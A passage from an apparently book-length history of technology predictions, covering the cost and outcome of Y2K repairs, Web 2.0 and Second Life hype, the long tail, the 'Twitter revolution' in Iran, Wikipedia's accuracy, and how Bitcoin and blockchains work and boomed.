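In June 1998, when Gallup offered only "major" or "minor" problems as answers, 48% chose "major". Worry fell over the next 18 months even as people heard more about the subject. By December 1999 most people agreed with Koskinen rather than Yardeni. Stockpiling still rose, perhaps because a few bottles of water cost little and would be useful if something unlikely happened. Estimates of stockpiling also depend on how the question is asked. When Gallup asked people to name their precautions without showing them a list, only 20% mentioned food.

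### What the repairs cost

Nobody kept a full account of the spending. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business spent about $100 billion, while Gartner put it at $150 billion to $225 billion. Koskinen thought $200 billion was about right for the whole world, while the research firm IDC estimated $320 billion and a *Newsweek* journalist estimated $500 billion. Gartner's forecast of $600 billion was therefore too high, though possibly by less than a factor of two. Gartner was also advising many of those whose spending it was forecasting.

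The federal government's spending is better documented, at about $8.5 billion. In February 1997 the government had estimated only $2.3 billion, according to *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999), a report by GAO, Congress's auditors. *Y2000 Preparedness and Its Impact on the Federal Government* (1997), by the consultancy INPUT, forecast $10.9 billion, which was much closer. Companies also underestimated their costs. AT&T's estimate rose from $300 million to $900 million.

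Organisations spent part of the money on new systems that they would have needed within a few years anyway. Koskinen estimated that federal agencies replaced old systems instead of repairing them in 20% to 25% of cases.

### What failed in January 2000

The Senate committee collected hundreds of reported faults, though it could not verify each one or be sure that the date had caused it. Most were wrong dates. A court in South Korea issued summonses dated 1900, and a register office in England put 1900 on birth certificates. Others stopped something from working:

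- The ground station of an American military intelligence satellite system failed shortly after midnight Greenwich time.
- Medicare, the American health insurance scheme for the elderly, paid out $50 million a day late.
- About 800 slot machines in Delaware shut down.
- The tills and all other systems at a Godiva chocolate shop in New York were down for up to three hours.
- Breathalysers that the Hong Kong police used were out of order for up to ten days.

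Some repairs caused faults. In Milwaukee, the telephone company updated its software for 2000, and the new version put so many errors into the government listings that the company agreed to reprint them.

The worst known case was at a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England. Its program for estimating the risk of Down's syndrome relied partly on the mother's age, which it calculated wrongly from January 2000. The program gave wrong results for 154 pregnant women before staff traced the fault in May. Four of the women later had babies with the condition.

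### Was the work necessary?

Yardeni's 70% forecast left a 30% chance that the predicted outcome would not happen, but he did not use this as a defence. On 3 January he said that if the next few days went smoothly, "I'll say I was wrong" (IndustryWeek, 2000).

Officials thought the repairs had worked. Koskinen said that without them the New York Stock Exchange could not have opened on 3 January and payroll systems would have failed. Los Angeles County estimated that about 60% of its computerised systems would have stopped. Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000) reports that Stephen Horn, chairman of the House subcommittee on the problem, argued that listed companies' boards would never have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. That argument is weak, because listed telecoms companies were wasting billions on fibre at the time.

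The Australian economist John Quiggin (2004) argued in *The Y2K scare*, as he had in newspaper columns before the event, that most of the money spent on the problem was wasted. His main evidence was that places that did little to prepare had few problems. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and much of eastern Europe almost ignored the subject, yet neither had serious trouble, nor did millions of small businesses. Quiggin thought that outside a few critical systems, organisations should have waited and corrected faults as they appeared, a policy known as "fix on failure".

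He attributed the overspending to managers' incentives. A manager who argued for waiting would gain little by being right and would be blamed if something broke, while one who repaired everything could always credit the repairs for a quiet January. The threat of lawsuits added to the pressure to repair, especially in the United States and other English-speaking countries, which spent the most.

Defenders of the repairs have four answers to his evidence from Italy and small companies.

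**Latecomers used other people's work.** In 1996 repairing one line of a large business program cost $1 to $2, and experts expected the price to pass $4 by 1998. Automatic tools instead cut it to a few cents, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000). Latecomers also learned from earlier tests which equipment they could ignore. Quiggin replied that Australia could therefore have waited too. This is reasonable for a single country or a small firm, but if everybody had waited, nobody would have produced the tools or test results. Large banks also needed several years to do the work.

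The Senate committee thought outsiders had underestimated how much repair work seemingly idle countries did in the last two months of 1999. Many organisations also simply set their clocks back. Quiggin cites an official's estimate that only 15% of Italians knew what the millennium bug was, but that is weak evidence of what Italian banks were doing. He also notes that Italy repaired only its critical systems, which supports his argument if those repairs were enough.

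Some countries depended less on computers. Many power stations and telephone exchanges in poorer countries used analogue controls that did not use the date. Quiggin accepts this explanation for very poor countries but rightly calls it absurd for Italy. He adds that less advanced computer users should have been more vulnerable because of their old software.

Many organisations fixed Y2K faults without publicising them. In surveys before the date change, more than 70% of companies said they had already had a Y2K fault, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Thirty-two countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents on the official international website, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Senator Robert Bennett, the committee's chairman, told the Senate that many people abroad had been too embarrassed to talk, according to the Deseret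 News (2000). This shows that the faults were real and common, and that most organisations could fix them quickly, as Quiggin argued.

Quiggin also made an argument that people could have checked before 2000. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, so their accounting software had to handle the new date early. Gartner had expected 35% of failures to come in 1999 and 65% from 1 January 2000 onwards, or about twice as many. Since nobody had reported a critical failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was also zero.

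The estimate was good but less certain than it looks. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would have been a 5% chance of none occurring, and about six would have been expected from 2000. Six failures could have been serious for the organisations concerned, though not for the world economy. The early test also covered accounting systems better than clocks and control equipment, and large organisations had repaired many of their critical systems by then.

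"Fix on failure" also requires somebody to notice the failure. A slot machine that shuts down is easy to notice, but the Sheffield program's wrong results looked plausible, and it kept producing them for almost five months.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. In his essay *Y2K*, written 25 years after the event, and in replies to readers, Quiggin agreed that the problem was serious for large organisations whose critical systems needed correct dates, and that their repairs succeeded. He objected to applying the same standard everywhere. During the Y2K preparations he was on the board of a government body that mainly published reports, where the recommended checks included the microwave ovens.

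### The preparedness paradox

UPI's *Major Y2K problems remain spotty, minor* (2000) reported that less than 12 hours after midnight reached the American mainland, officials were already answering questions about whether the predictions had been overblown. Such questions are an example of the preparedness paradox, in which good preparation for a disaster limits the harm, and the lack of harm makes the preparation look unnecessary. The phrase was in use by 1949 and became common during the Covid-19 pandemic.

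In *The last word on Y2K*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (2000) invented a parable about the Year 2000 problem. Just before the year 1000, a German town hears that the new century will bring rats and hires rat preventers at great expense. No rats appear, and the embarrassed city fathers demand to know what they paid for.

The paradox also works in reverse, since a rat preventer can claim credit for years when no rats were coming. A quiet outcome after thorough preparation is therefore almost no evidence for either side. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an organisation had a 99% chance of avoiding disruption if the bug was harmless. If the bug was dangerous, the chance was 90% with repairs and 10% without. A quiet January at a repaired bank would then be only 1.1 times as likely if the bug was harmless as if it was dangerous (99 ÷ 90). At an unrepaired bank, it would be about ten times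 as likely (99 ÷ 10). We can learn much only from unrepaired systems, so Quiggin's examples matter, as does whether Italy was really unprepared.

Several kinds of evidence could separate "never dangerous" from "fixed in time":

- *Tests on unrepaired systems.* Engineers turned clocks forward on many systems before repairing them, and a sample of the results would show how many would have failed, and how badly. Only fragments are public, such as the missile warning test and Los Angeles County's estimate, which the county made of its own systems.
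- *Comparisons of similar organisations.* Surveys found faults at more than 15% of small businesses in France and about 5% of private firms in Britain. To be useful here, they would also have to show which firms had made repairs.
- *Comparisons of countries.* The International Y2K Cooperation Center adjusted spending for the number of automated systems in 50 countries and got a range from $318 in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. But there is no reliable count of failures to set beside it, because so many countries reported none.
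- *Systems that people missed.* The Sheffield case is the clearest example, but nobody has collected such cases systematically.

IBM was already counting infections before the panic over the Michelangelo virus, but nobody did anything similar for Y2K. Australia's national effort cost an estimated A$12 billion, yet the government's report on it was 17 pages long and did not weigh costs against benefits. A National Academies Press study of the US Air Force's repairs noted that "surprisingly little analysis" followed 1 January 2000, doubtless because so many people had dismissed the problem as a hoax.

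The surviving evidence suggests that the need for repairs varied by system. Without them, many large financial and administrative systems would probably have failed, since tests showed that their date arithmetic was wrong. Embedded chips were rarely dangerous, and most small businesses could have waited to make repairs. Nobody knows how the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on the problem were divided among these three groups.

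Americans have become more dismissive of the Y2K problem since the date change. Three days before it, 59% called the warnings a necessary precaution and 38% an overreaction, according to Gallup's *Public Skepticism About Extent of Y2K Computer Problems Proves Accurate* (2000). When YouGov asked Americans aged 30 and over in January 2024, 68% called Y2K an exaggerated problem that wasted time and resources, and 14% called it a serious problem that people had managed effectively. Only 7% remembered their families stockpiling supplies, though some respondents had been small children at the time.

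## Web 2.0 and virtual worlds, 2004 to 2012

The Web soon regained its reputation after the dot-com crash. Early in 2004, the technical publisher O'Reilly Media was planning a conference with an events company when an O'Reilly executive remarked that the firms that had survived the crash seemed to have things in common. The companies called the conference Web 2.0. Tim O'Reilly, the publisher's founder, tried to define the term in *What Is Web 2.0* (2005). By then, a Google search for it found 9.5 million mentions.

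O'Reilly's main idea was that the best online services improve as more people use them. BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, cuts each file into fragments, and everyone who downloads a fragment also passes it on, so popular files arrive faster than obscure ones. Amazon started with the same book catalogue as its competitors, but its customers kept adding reviews. O'Reilly also expected companies to update software continuously instead of selling new versions, seek control of data that would be expensive to recreate, and write programs that worked across phones, music players and PCs.

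Several techniques went with this:

- AJAX: code in a web page fetches data in the background, so that a user can drag a map, for example, without reloading the page.
- RSS: a site publishes a list of its latest entries in a standard format, and readers subscribe to it.
- Permalinks: every blog entry gets a lasting address of its own, so other people can link to it and argue with it.
- REST: one program requests data from another through ordinary web addresses. Amazon reported that 95% of the use of its web services took this simple form.
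- Tagging: users label photographs or links with any words they like, with no fixed list of categories.

The definition of Web 2.0 was loose, as O'Reilly admitted. Many start-ups that used the label had nothing to do with the idea, and two of the model examples, Napster and BitTorrent, were not web applications. O'Reilly's publishing company was also selling conference tickets under the name.

In an IBM podcast in July 2006, an interviewer suggested to Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the Web, that the first Web had connected computers and Web 2.0 connected people. "Totally not," he replied, and called Web 2.0 "a piece of jargon" that nobody could define (*developerWorks Interviews*, 2006). He said the Web had always been about people, and that his first browser had also been an editor because he wanted everyone to write as well as read. Clarke's report for the technology site *The Register*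 said he dismissed the term as "useless jargon", which is stronger than the transcript. In the same interview, Berners-Lee said that AJAX excited him and that blogs and wikis (websites that readers can edit) were at last doing what he had hoped for.

He was right about the design. But he also said he had always been frustrated that most people could not write on the Web, and that changed in the 2000s. The phrase "Web 2.0" was too vague to be true or false, but the people who used it made more specific claims, some of which can be checked.

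### Second Life

Second Life was a three-dimensional online world that the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003. Users moved around as animated figures called avatars, built houses and clothes, and sold them to each other for a currency they could exchange for dollars. In the autumn of 2006, companies were opening branches there and Reuters had assigned it a correspondent. MediaShift (2006) criticized *BusinessWeek*'s photo essay on Second Life as effectively a series of advertisements. Congressman George Miller held a press conference in Second Life through his avatar.

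Reporters treated Linden Lab's count of Second Life "residents" as a count of people. Boing Boing (2006) listed examples from *The New York Times* ("a population of a million"), CNN (1.2 million users) and *Fortune* (1.3 million members). But each resident was an account, and one person could open several. About a fifth of the latest million accounts had never been used to log in.

Clay Shirky, who taught at New York University and compiled the list, had published his first analysis of Second Life that December on the gossip site Valleywag. According to Zuckerman's summary in *Clay Shirky* (2006), Second Life had about two million accounts, but only 600,000 had logged in during the previous two months, and about 85% of people who tried it soon left. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people were logged in at any moment. Shirky called this a "Try Me" virus, because people read about Second Life, visited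 once, and became immune.

David Kirkpatrick, who had written the *Fortune* sentence, defended himself in CNNMoney's *Why Second Life Numbers DO Matter* (2007). He conceded that "members" was inaccurate but pointed out that hours of use had doubled in six months. He also noted that Linden Lab published far more data than MySpace, the largest social network, which claimed 135 million accounts without saying how many were active. Shirky replied below the article that nobody in the press had asked how many people came back. Kirkpatrick then asked, and Linden Lab's chief executive told him that 1,525,670 people had logged in at least once, counting each e-mail address or payment record as a person, and that 252,284 had logged in more than 30 days after signing up.

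| Measure, around January 2007 | Number | Share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents" | 2,300,000 | 100% |
| People who had ever logged in | 1,525,670 | 66% |
| People who had come back after 30 days | 252,284 | 11% |
| People online at a given moment | up to 20,000 | under 1% |

Shirky projected a year of growth in Second Life from two measures. The number of registered residents had increased by 77% in two months, a rate that would have produced 70 million by the end of 2007. There were a quarter of a million returning users, and at the 23% monthly growth that had impressed Kirkpatrick, they would number three million after a year. Even that was optimistic. Registrations rose to more than 14 million by mid-2008, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Virtual Worlds Outlook Good*, but only about one newcomer in ten was still using Second Life after three months.

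In April 2007 Gartner predicted that 80% of active Internet users would have a "second life" in some virtual world, not necessarily Linden Lab's, by the end of 2011. This forecast was repeated more widely than the cautions Gartner gave with it. According to iTnews' *Most web users to have 'second life' by 2011*, Gartner analyst Steve Prentice said that growth was lower than it appeared, that no company had made a virtual world into a profitable sales channel, and that firms should avoid large projects.

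Some specialists objected to Gartner's forecast immediately. In *80% with a Second Life*, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2007) gave it an outside chance of coming true if Gartner meant that people would have tried such a world once, and "no chance" if it meant active participation. But Walk (2007), who had worked at Linden Lab and coined the name Second Life, disagreed. In *Gartner Gets an Avatar*, he wrote that he did not think the forecast was hyperbole, given how fast worlds for children and teenagers were growing.

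The measurements supported Downes, though even his estimate was too high. In surveys of Americans that the Pew Research Center (2010) published a year before Gartner's deadline, 4% of adult Internet users and 8% of online teenagers visited virtual worlds. Teenagers' use had not been growing either. It was 10% in early 2008, and the difference is within the margin of error. Gartner's forecast was for the whole world, but it is hard to see how other countries could have closed a twentyfold gap.

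In May 2008 Gartner reported that nine out of ten corporate ventures into virtual worlds failed within 18 months. They often failed because companies had wanted to look "cool" or copy a competitor, according to Silicon Republic's *Corporate virtual worlds implode at hyper speed* (2008). Engadget's *Study says 90% of virtual worlds don't last 18 months* (2008) noted that Gartner still expected 70% of organisations to be using virtual worlds by 2012. Gartner (2022) similarly forecast that a quarter of all people, about two billion, would spend at least an hour a day in "the metaverse" by 2026, but most companies had stopped talking about the metaverse by 2024.

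Second Life itself did not collapse. Hypergrid Business' *Virtual world usage accelerates* (2011) cites Nielsen figures showing that its players spent an average of 611 minutes a week there in May 2011, down from a peak of 842 two years earlier but up from 2010. A small group of people liked it very much, which Shirky had never denied. He had disputed only that the group was large.

### The long tail

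The "long tail" was the most influential business idea of the period, and O'Reilly built it into the definition of Web 2.0. Chris Anderson, the editor of *Wired*, introduced it in *The Long Tail*, a 2004 article that became a book in 2006. Shops have limited shelf space and stock what sells, while an online store can list everything. On a chart of products ranked by sales, the thousands that each sell a few copies form a long tail to the right of the hits. Anderson argued that these small sales would add up to a market at least as big as the market for hits, and that customers who could find exactly what they liked would drift away from the hits. In the stock example, he said that more than half of Amazon's book sales came from outside the top 130,000 titles, which was as many as a large bookshop carried, although Amazon did not publish such data.

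Anita Elberse of Harvard Business School tested the idea in *Should You Invest in the Long Tail?* (Elberse, 2008). Over three months in 2006, more than 60,000 subscribers to Rhapsody, a music service with over a million tracks, gave 32% of their plays to the top 1% of tracks and 78% to the top 10%. At Quickflix, an Australian DVD-by-post rental company, the top 10% of titles made up 48% of rentals. In a sample of home videos sold in the United States, the number of titles selling only a few copies a week almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, the number selling none quadrupled, and the number making up the top tenth of sales fell by more than half.

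Customers also did not behave as Anderson had supposed. People who rented at least one of Quickflix's most obscure films rented an average of 50 films in six months, compared with 20 for those who rented a popular one. More than a third of the films the first group watched came from the most popular tenth of titles. They were heavy viewers who moved on from popular films to obscure ones, and they rated the obscure ones lower.

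Anderson's reply, *Excellent HBR piece challenging the Long Tail* (2008), accepted her analysis but not her definition of the "head", which he took to be whatever the largest physical shop stocked. The top 1% of Rhapsody's catalogue was about 10,000 tracks, the entire stock of a typical Wal-Mart, so he counted everything beyond it as tail, and the tail had 68% of the plays. *Has "The Long Tail" been refuted?* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, agreed with him, saying that the theory might be oversold but that these data did little to weaken it.

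The same records support both Anderson and Elberse because they were answering different questions. By Elberse's totals, the 10,000 or so most popular tracks averaged nearly 1,000 plays each over the three months, and the 940,000 tracks in the bottom 90% averaged about 7.5. A service that carries all the tracks gains a lot from the tail, but a musician in the tail gains almost nothing, and neither does a record company that gives up hits to look for such musicians. Anderson also claimed that demand would move away from the hits over time, but Elberse found the opposite trend. Serguei Netessine, who studied film rentals from 2001 to 2005, told Knowledge at Wharton that he found no long-tail effect and, if anything, a growing concentration at the top.

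Streaming has since provided a much larger test. Townsend (2026), in *Music streams grew by almost 10% to 5.1 trillion in 2025*, reports that listeners played 253 million different tracks in 2025, and that 541,000 of them, each with between one million and 50 million plays, made up 49% of the total. Those 541,000 tracks are more than ten times as many as Anderson's highest estimate of what a Wal-Mart could stock. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks*, 88% of tracks had 1,000 plays or fewer. Even at 1,000 plays each, they would have made up only about 4% of listening. Listeners do play far more tracks than the old shops could stock, but most available tracks still have almost no audience.

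### The "Twitter revolution" in Iran

Large protests followed Iran's presidential election of 12 June 2009, after the authorities declared Mahmoud Ahmadinejad the winner. The government soon restricted Western reporters' movements, and they relied on messages from Twitter, then a three-year-old service for posts of up to 140 characters. Commentators spoke of a Twitter revolution. The US State Department asked the company to postpone maintenance that would have interrupted the service, and Mark Pfeifle, a former national security official, proposed Twitter for the Nobel Peace Prize.

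Very few Iranians were using Twitter. The analytics firm Sysomos counted 19,235 accounts that gave Iran as their location, about one for every 3,800 inhabitants. This count was probably too high, since sympathisers abroad were switching their location to Tehran to confuse the police. Moeed Ahmad, Al Jazeera's head of new media, said his staff could confirm only 60 active accounts in Tehran, and that the number fell to six after the authorities clamped down.

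The worldwide discussion was much larger. The Web Ecology Project, a group of American researchers, recorded about two million posts on the election from some 480,000 users in under three weeks. If all 19,235 of Sysomos's accounts had taken part, they would have made up 4% of the participants. Even in America, only 2% of online adults used Twitter on a typical day, according to *Eight percent of online Americans use Twitter* (2010).

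Golnaz Esfandiari, an Iranian-born journalist at Radio Free Europe, argued in *Foreign Policy* a year later that the protesters had organised mostly by word of mouth, with some help from text messages, e-mail and blogs. Her account is much more plausible than one in which 60 Twitter users, or even 19,000, organised the protests. Twitter did help get news and links to videos out of the country. Journalists were following the protests through Twitter and assumed that Iranians were too.

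### Wikipedia and *Nature*

The sceptics' predictions about Wikipedia were much less accurate. Volunteers had been writing the encyclopaedia since 2001, and anyone could edit almost any page. O'Reilly's list of contrasts put Wikipedia under Web 2.0 and Britannica Online under Web 1.0. In 2004 Robert McHenry, a former editor-in-chief of *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, compared a reader of Wikipedia to a visitor to a public lavatory, who cannot know who used it last. He expected articles to get worse as careless editors followed careful ones. His criticism gained support in November 2005, when the retired newspaper editor John Seigenthaler revealed that his Wikipedia biography had for four months falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy.

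Two weeks later the journal *Nature* published a comparison of Wikipedia and Britannica. Its reporters had taken articles on the same scientific subjects from both websites and sent each pair to a specialist, without saying which was which. They received 42 usable reviews. The reviewers found four serious errors, such as misunderstandings of important concepts, in each encyclopaedia. They also found 162 smaller errors, omissions or misleading statements in Wikipedia, roughly four per article, and 123 in Britannica, roughly three per article.

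Britannica demanded a retraction in March 2006. It objected that *Nature* had sent reviewers extracts and rearranged text, some of it from Britannica's yearbook or student edition. It also said that nobody had checked the reviewers' complaints, many of which were matters of opinion, and that *Nature* had presented the result as close to a draw although Wikipedia had almost a third more errors. *Nature* refused, saying that the reviewers had not known which encyclopedia they were reading, so any carelessness would have affected both equally.

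This answers the second objection but not the first. The blind design would not correct for a reviewer marking down a Britannica article for omitting something that *Nature* had cut, so the real gap may have been wider than four to three. The articles were also all on science, which suited Wikipedia's early volunteers. Even so, McHenry's prediction was wrong. He had said that the method could not work, but after less than five years unpaid amateurs were making only somewhat more mistakes than the best-known encyclopaedia in English.

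Later findings on Wikipedia's quality varied by subject. In 2014 a group of German pharmacologists checked its entries on 100 common drugs against textbooks and found them 99.7% accurate but only 84% complete. The same year an American team reported that nine out of ten Wikipedia articles on the costliest medical conditions contained statements that conflicted with published research. In 2018 Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu compared almost 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics from Wikipedia and Britannica. Wikipedia's articles leaned further towards the Democrats' vocabulary, but the difference was smaller in articles with many revisions, whereas McHenry had expected articles to get worse as people edited them.

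Britannica stopped printing in 2012. Sales of the printed volumes had already collapsed in the 1990s, when encyclopaedias on CD-ROM became cheap, so Wikipedia was not the main cause.

### What specialists forecast for 2014 and 2020

Pew and Elon University also invited technologists, academics, executives and writers to agree or disagree with short scenarios about the future. They published reports in January 2005 (1,286 respondents, surveyed in late 2004), 2006 (742) and 2008 (about 1,200, of whom 578 counted as experts). The samples were not random, so the percentages describe only the people who answered. The scenarios also often combined several claims, and respondents who agreed with only some of them had no good way to say so.

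| Survey | Scenario | Agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004, for 2014 | A devastating attack on America's information networks or power grid | 66% | Did not happen |
| | More surveillance by governments and businesses | 59% | Happened |
| | 90% of Americans online from home over much faster lines | about half | About 70% had broadband at home |
| | More than half of American votes cast online | 32% | Did not happen |
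| 2006, for 2020 | Virtual reality makes most people in advanced communities more productive, but many become addicted | 56% | Did not happen |
| | People who reject technology form a separate group, and some commit violence | 58% | No such group, though arsonists attacked British phone masts in 2020 |
| 2008, for 2020 | Mobile devices are most people's main way to go online | 77% | Happened |
| | Talking and touching are common ways of using devices | 64% | Happened |
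| | Most well-equipped users spend part of the day in virtual or augmented worlds | 55% | Did not happen |
| | People are more tolerant than in 2008, thanks partly to the Internet | 32% | Hard to measure, but few would claim it |

The specialists did best when they extended trends already visible in the data. Mobile subscriptions had been climbing for a decade by 2008, and the iPhone had made touch screens popular the year before. The specialists did worst on sudden catastrophes and on virtual worlds. A majority backed the virtual-world predictions in both 2006 and 2008. Shirky's figures had been public for a year by 2008, but the published account of the 2008 survey cited Gartner's 80% forecast as background.

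Social networks got much less attention in the scenarios, although they were already growing much faster. One scenario from 2004 suggested that the Internet would make people's social circles far larger and so increase trust, and about 40% agreed. The prediction of larger social circles came true. Pew Research Center's *Toplines for teen surveys* (2010), which also covers adults, shows that the share of adult American Internet users on sites such as MySpace and Facebook rose from 8% in February 2005 to 29% in May 2008 and 61% in May 2010.

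Some prominent parts of Web 2.0 declined. The share of online teenagers who kept a blog fell from 28% in 2006 to 14% in 2009, although O'Reilly had called blogging one of the most highly touted features of the Web 2.0 era. News Corporation bought MySpace's parent company for $580 million in 2005 and sold MySpace for about $35 million in 2011. The last Web 2.0 Summit took place that autumn, and people now use the term "Web 2.0" mostly as a name for the period. Facebook, however, kept growing. It passed a billion monthly users in 2012 and has since passed three billion.

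The harms grew too, and forecasters had mostly expected different ones. The 2006 scenario about violence concerned people who refused to use the technology. In 2008 most respondents doubted that the Internet would make people more tolerant, and many expected it to help bigots find each other. Those answers were the closest any of these surveys came to predicting what happened in Myanmar. People there used the Internet mainly through Facebook, and soldiers and nationalist monks used it to spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh after the army attacked their villages in August 2017. In March 2018 the head of a UN fact-finding mission said social media had played a "determining role", and that November Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent its platform from being used to incite violence.

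## Bitcoin, blockchains and Web3, 2008 to 2026

In 2021 many investors expected Web3, a new version of the Web, to take power away from companies such as Facebook. People would keep their money, artworks and online identities on blockchains, which are shared records that no single company controls. Blockchains came from Bitcoin, a digital currency that somebody using the name Satoshi Nakamoto described in a 2008 paper and launched in January 2009.

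Promoters claimed that blockchains would replace ordinary databases, that people would make payments on blockchains, and that the tokens recorded there would keep a market price. These claims later fared very differently.

### How a blockchain works

A digital coin is only data, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the one ledger that counts. Bitcoin instead gives a full copy of the ledger to every computer that wants one, and these computers, called nodes, need a way to agree on each new entry. Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchain Technology Overview*, explained the method for NIST, the US government's standards institute. Suppose Anna sends Ben one bitcoin:

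1. Anna's software signs the payment with her private key, a secret number, and sends it to other nodes. They check the signature with a matching public key and look in the ledger to see that she has not already spent the coin.
2. Nodes called miners collect waiting payments into a block. Each block also contains a hash of the block before it. A hash is a short fingerprint that a fixed formula computes from any data, and changing one character of the data changes the whole fingerprint.
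3. Each miner adds an arbitrary number to its block and computes the block's own hash. If the result is above a target, the miner changes the number and tries again. Nobody knows a better method than trial and error.
4. The first miner to get below the target sends the block to everyone else. They check it with a single calculation, add it to their copies of the ledger and start on the next block. The winner collects fees and some newly created bitcoins.

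This puzzle is the "proof of work". In a small example from Yaga and colleagues, the task is to find a number that, written after the word "blockchain", produces a hash beginning with six zeros. Each character of the hash can take 16 values, so on average one try in 16⁶, or about 17 million, succeeds. Counting up from zero, they found an answer at 10,730,895. Bitcoin's puzzle is much harder, and by late 2025 the world's miners were making about a billion trillion tries a second.

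The work needed to add each block makes the payment history hard to alter. If Anna changes an old payment, the hash of that block changes and no longer matches the copy in the next block. She must then solve the puzzles for that block and every later one again, while the other miners keep extending the original chain. Nodes accept the chain with the most work in it, so she can count on replacing the original only if she controls more than half of the network's computing power. Every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, the software adjusts the difficulty so that a new block still appears roughly every ten minutes. Extra machines therefore make the ledger harder to falsify but not faster.

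Running a payment system without a bank is expensive. Bitcoin used about as much electricity as Ireland, according to some estimates in 2018. Miners pay for the electricity mainly with the new bitcoins they receive, 3.125 per block since 2024. At about $60,000 a bitcoin, the price in late November 2026, that is nearly $190,000 a block, or about $60 for each of roughly 3,000 payments. Senders pay only a small part of this in fees. Everyone who holds bitcoins bears the rest, because new coins dilute the value of existing ones. Ethereum, the second-largest blockchain, cut its electricity use by more than 99% in 2022 by replacing mining with a system in which people who deposit coins take turns adding blocks.

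Users still have to trust the cryptography and the programmers who write the software, and trust miners not to collude. "You do need trust," Yaga said in Machine Design's *NIST Report Explains Blockchain*, "Just not a trusted third party, like a bank." Users must also look after their own private keys. Anyone who loses a key loses the coins, and a thief who steals a key can spend them, usually leaving the owner no way to get them back.

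### A few payments a second

Bitcoin's capacity depends on the size of a block, the size of a payment and the time between blocks. Nakamoto limited blocks to one million bytes in 2010. A simple payment takes about 250 bytes, so a block holds about 4,000 of them, and at one block every 600 seconds the network can process 4,000 ÷ 600 = 6.7 payments a second. Many payments are larger, and at an average of 500 bytes the rate falls to 3.3 a second, which is close to what the network processed in 2017. Visa processed about 3,500 transactions a second that year.

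A change to Bitcoin's software in August 2017 let blocks grow to nearly two million bytes in practice, which at best doubles the rate of payments. Matching Visa would mean handling 3,500 payments a second, at 500 bytes each, for the 600 seconds between blocks. Each block would then take up about a gigabyte, and the ledger would grow by 150 gigabytes a day. In October 2018, after almost ten years, the entire ledger took up about 175 gigabytes. Only large companies could afford to keep a copy of the faster-growing ledger, and everyone else would have to trust them. Producing blocks more often has a similar drawback, because miners would more often find rival blocks before hearing of each other's.

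Bitcoin's developers and miners argued about this limit for years. In August 2017 one faction split off to create Bitcoin Cash, with blocks of up to eight million bytes, but most users stayed with Bitcoin and its smaller blocks. Other developers built networks that handle small payments separately and record only the net result on the main ledger.

### The booms of 2017 and 2021

The price of a bitcoin rose from about $1,000 at the start of 2017 to almost $20,000 that December. Hundreds of new tokens appeared, mostly on Ethereum, a blockchain that can also run programs called smart contracts. In an initial coin offering, a start-up raised money by selling newly created tokens, often with little more than a white paper. These offerings raised more than $5 billion in 2017. In October 2018 the accounting firm Ernst & Young found that, among the leading offerings, 86% of the listed tokens traded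 below their first listed price and 30% had lost almost all their value.

Some companies gained value just by adding "blockchain" to their names. On 21 December 2017 Long Island Iced Tea Corp., a soft drinks firm in New York State, announced that it was renaming itself Long Blockchain, and its shares almost tripled that day. Nasdaq delisted it the next year, and regulators later accused three men of insider trading around the announcement.

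John McAfee, the source of the estimate of five million Michelangelo infections, became a cryptocurrency promoter. In 2017 he predicted that a bitcoin would cost $1 million by the end of 2020 and promised to eat part of his own body on television if he was wrong. The price at the end of 2020 was about $29,000, and by then he had withdrawn the promise. In 2021 federal prosecutors charged him with fraud, alleging that he and his associates had made more than $13 million by promoting tokens on Twitter without disclosing their own financial interest. He died in a Spanish prison before he could stand trial.

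The boom of 2021 was larger. At its peak in November, all cryptocurrencies together were worth about $3 trillion. Much of the excitement was about non-fungible tokens (NFTs), blockchain entries that record who owns a particular item, usually a digital picture. Most NFTs contain only a link to the picture. In March 2021 Christie's sold one by the artist Beeple for $69 million. In February 2022 the crypto exchange FTX ran a Super Bowl advertisement in which the comedian Larry David played a man who dismissed the wheel, the light bulb and then FTX. The exchange went bankrupt nine months later, and its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, is serving 25 years for fraud.

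Tim O'Reilly, who had popularised the term "Web 2.0", wrote in December 2021 that the name had described what survived the dot-com crash, and that nobody could say what Web3 was until crypto had also crashed. As a test, Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the messaging app Signal, made an NFT whose picture changed depending on where people viewed it. OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, took it down. The NFT also disappeared from his wallet software, although the token was still on the blockchain, because the wallet got its list of his NFTs from OpenSea. Marlinspike concluded that people do not want to run their own servers, so they end up reaching the blockchain through a few companies.

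Most Americans stayed out of cryptocurrency. In a Pew Research Center survey of September 2021, 16% said they had ever invested in, traded or used one, including 43% of men under 30. The overall share was 17% in both 2023 and 2024. In March 2023, 75% of those who had heard of cryptocurrency were not confident that the available ways of investing in it or using it were safe and reliable. The inflated expectations were therefore mostly those of investors, company executives and a fairly young minority, while the rest of the public was closer to the sceptical specialists.

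### Blockchains as databases

A bank or a shipping company can share records with its partners on a "permissioned" blockchain, which only approved organisations may join and which works without Bitcoin's mining puzzles. Most corporate blockchain projects took this form, and they had little to do with the price of any token.

Yaga and colleagues wrote their overview partly for managers considering blockchain projects. They thought most organisations began with the question "we want to use blockchain somewhere, where can we do that?" They considered blockchains useful where many scattered participants need a shared history of transactions and do not want a central authority. But they warned that a permissioned blockchain gives up much of the protection against tampering, since its owners can agree to replace any number of blocks. No blockchain can verify that the information people enter is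 true. If a shipping clerk records that a container has left port when it hasn't, the error stays on the record.

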